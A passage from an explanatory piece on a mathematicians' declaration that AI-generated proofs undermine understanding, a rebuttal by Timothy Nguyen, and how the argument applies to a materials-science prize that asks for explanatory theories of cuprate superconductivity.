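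More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". He accepts that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but argues that the form of that understanding has changed before. Some human proofs run to thousands of pages, and no single person can fully absorb them. He suggests that mathematicians could work together to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

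The declaration describes the problem as part of a wider one that also affects other sciences, according to the Korean news site iNews24. In materials science, the argument is weakest for the three problems that ask for a method. A chip maker could use an accurate method to design a better heat spreader even if nobody understood why the method worked. Understanding would still help, because a method that works on familiar materials may fail without warning on a new one.

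The other two problems require explanations, so the medallists' point applies much more directly. Researchers might train a neural network to predict the transition temperature of every cuprate and still not know why the electrons pair. This would greatly help the search for better superconductors, but it would not be the theory the prize requires. If the judges scored only predictions, they could end up awarding the prize for accurate predictions without an explanation. They could avoid this by also requiring the winner to explain the theory well enough for other physicists to use it on a problem of their own.
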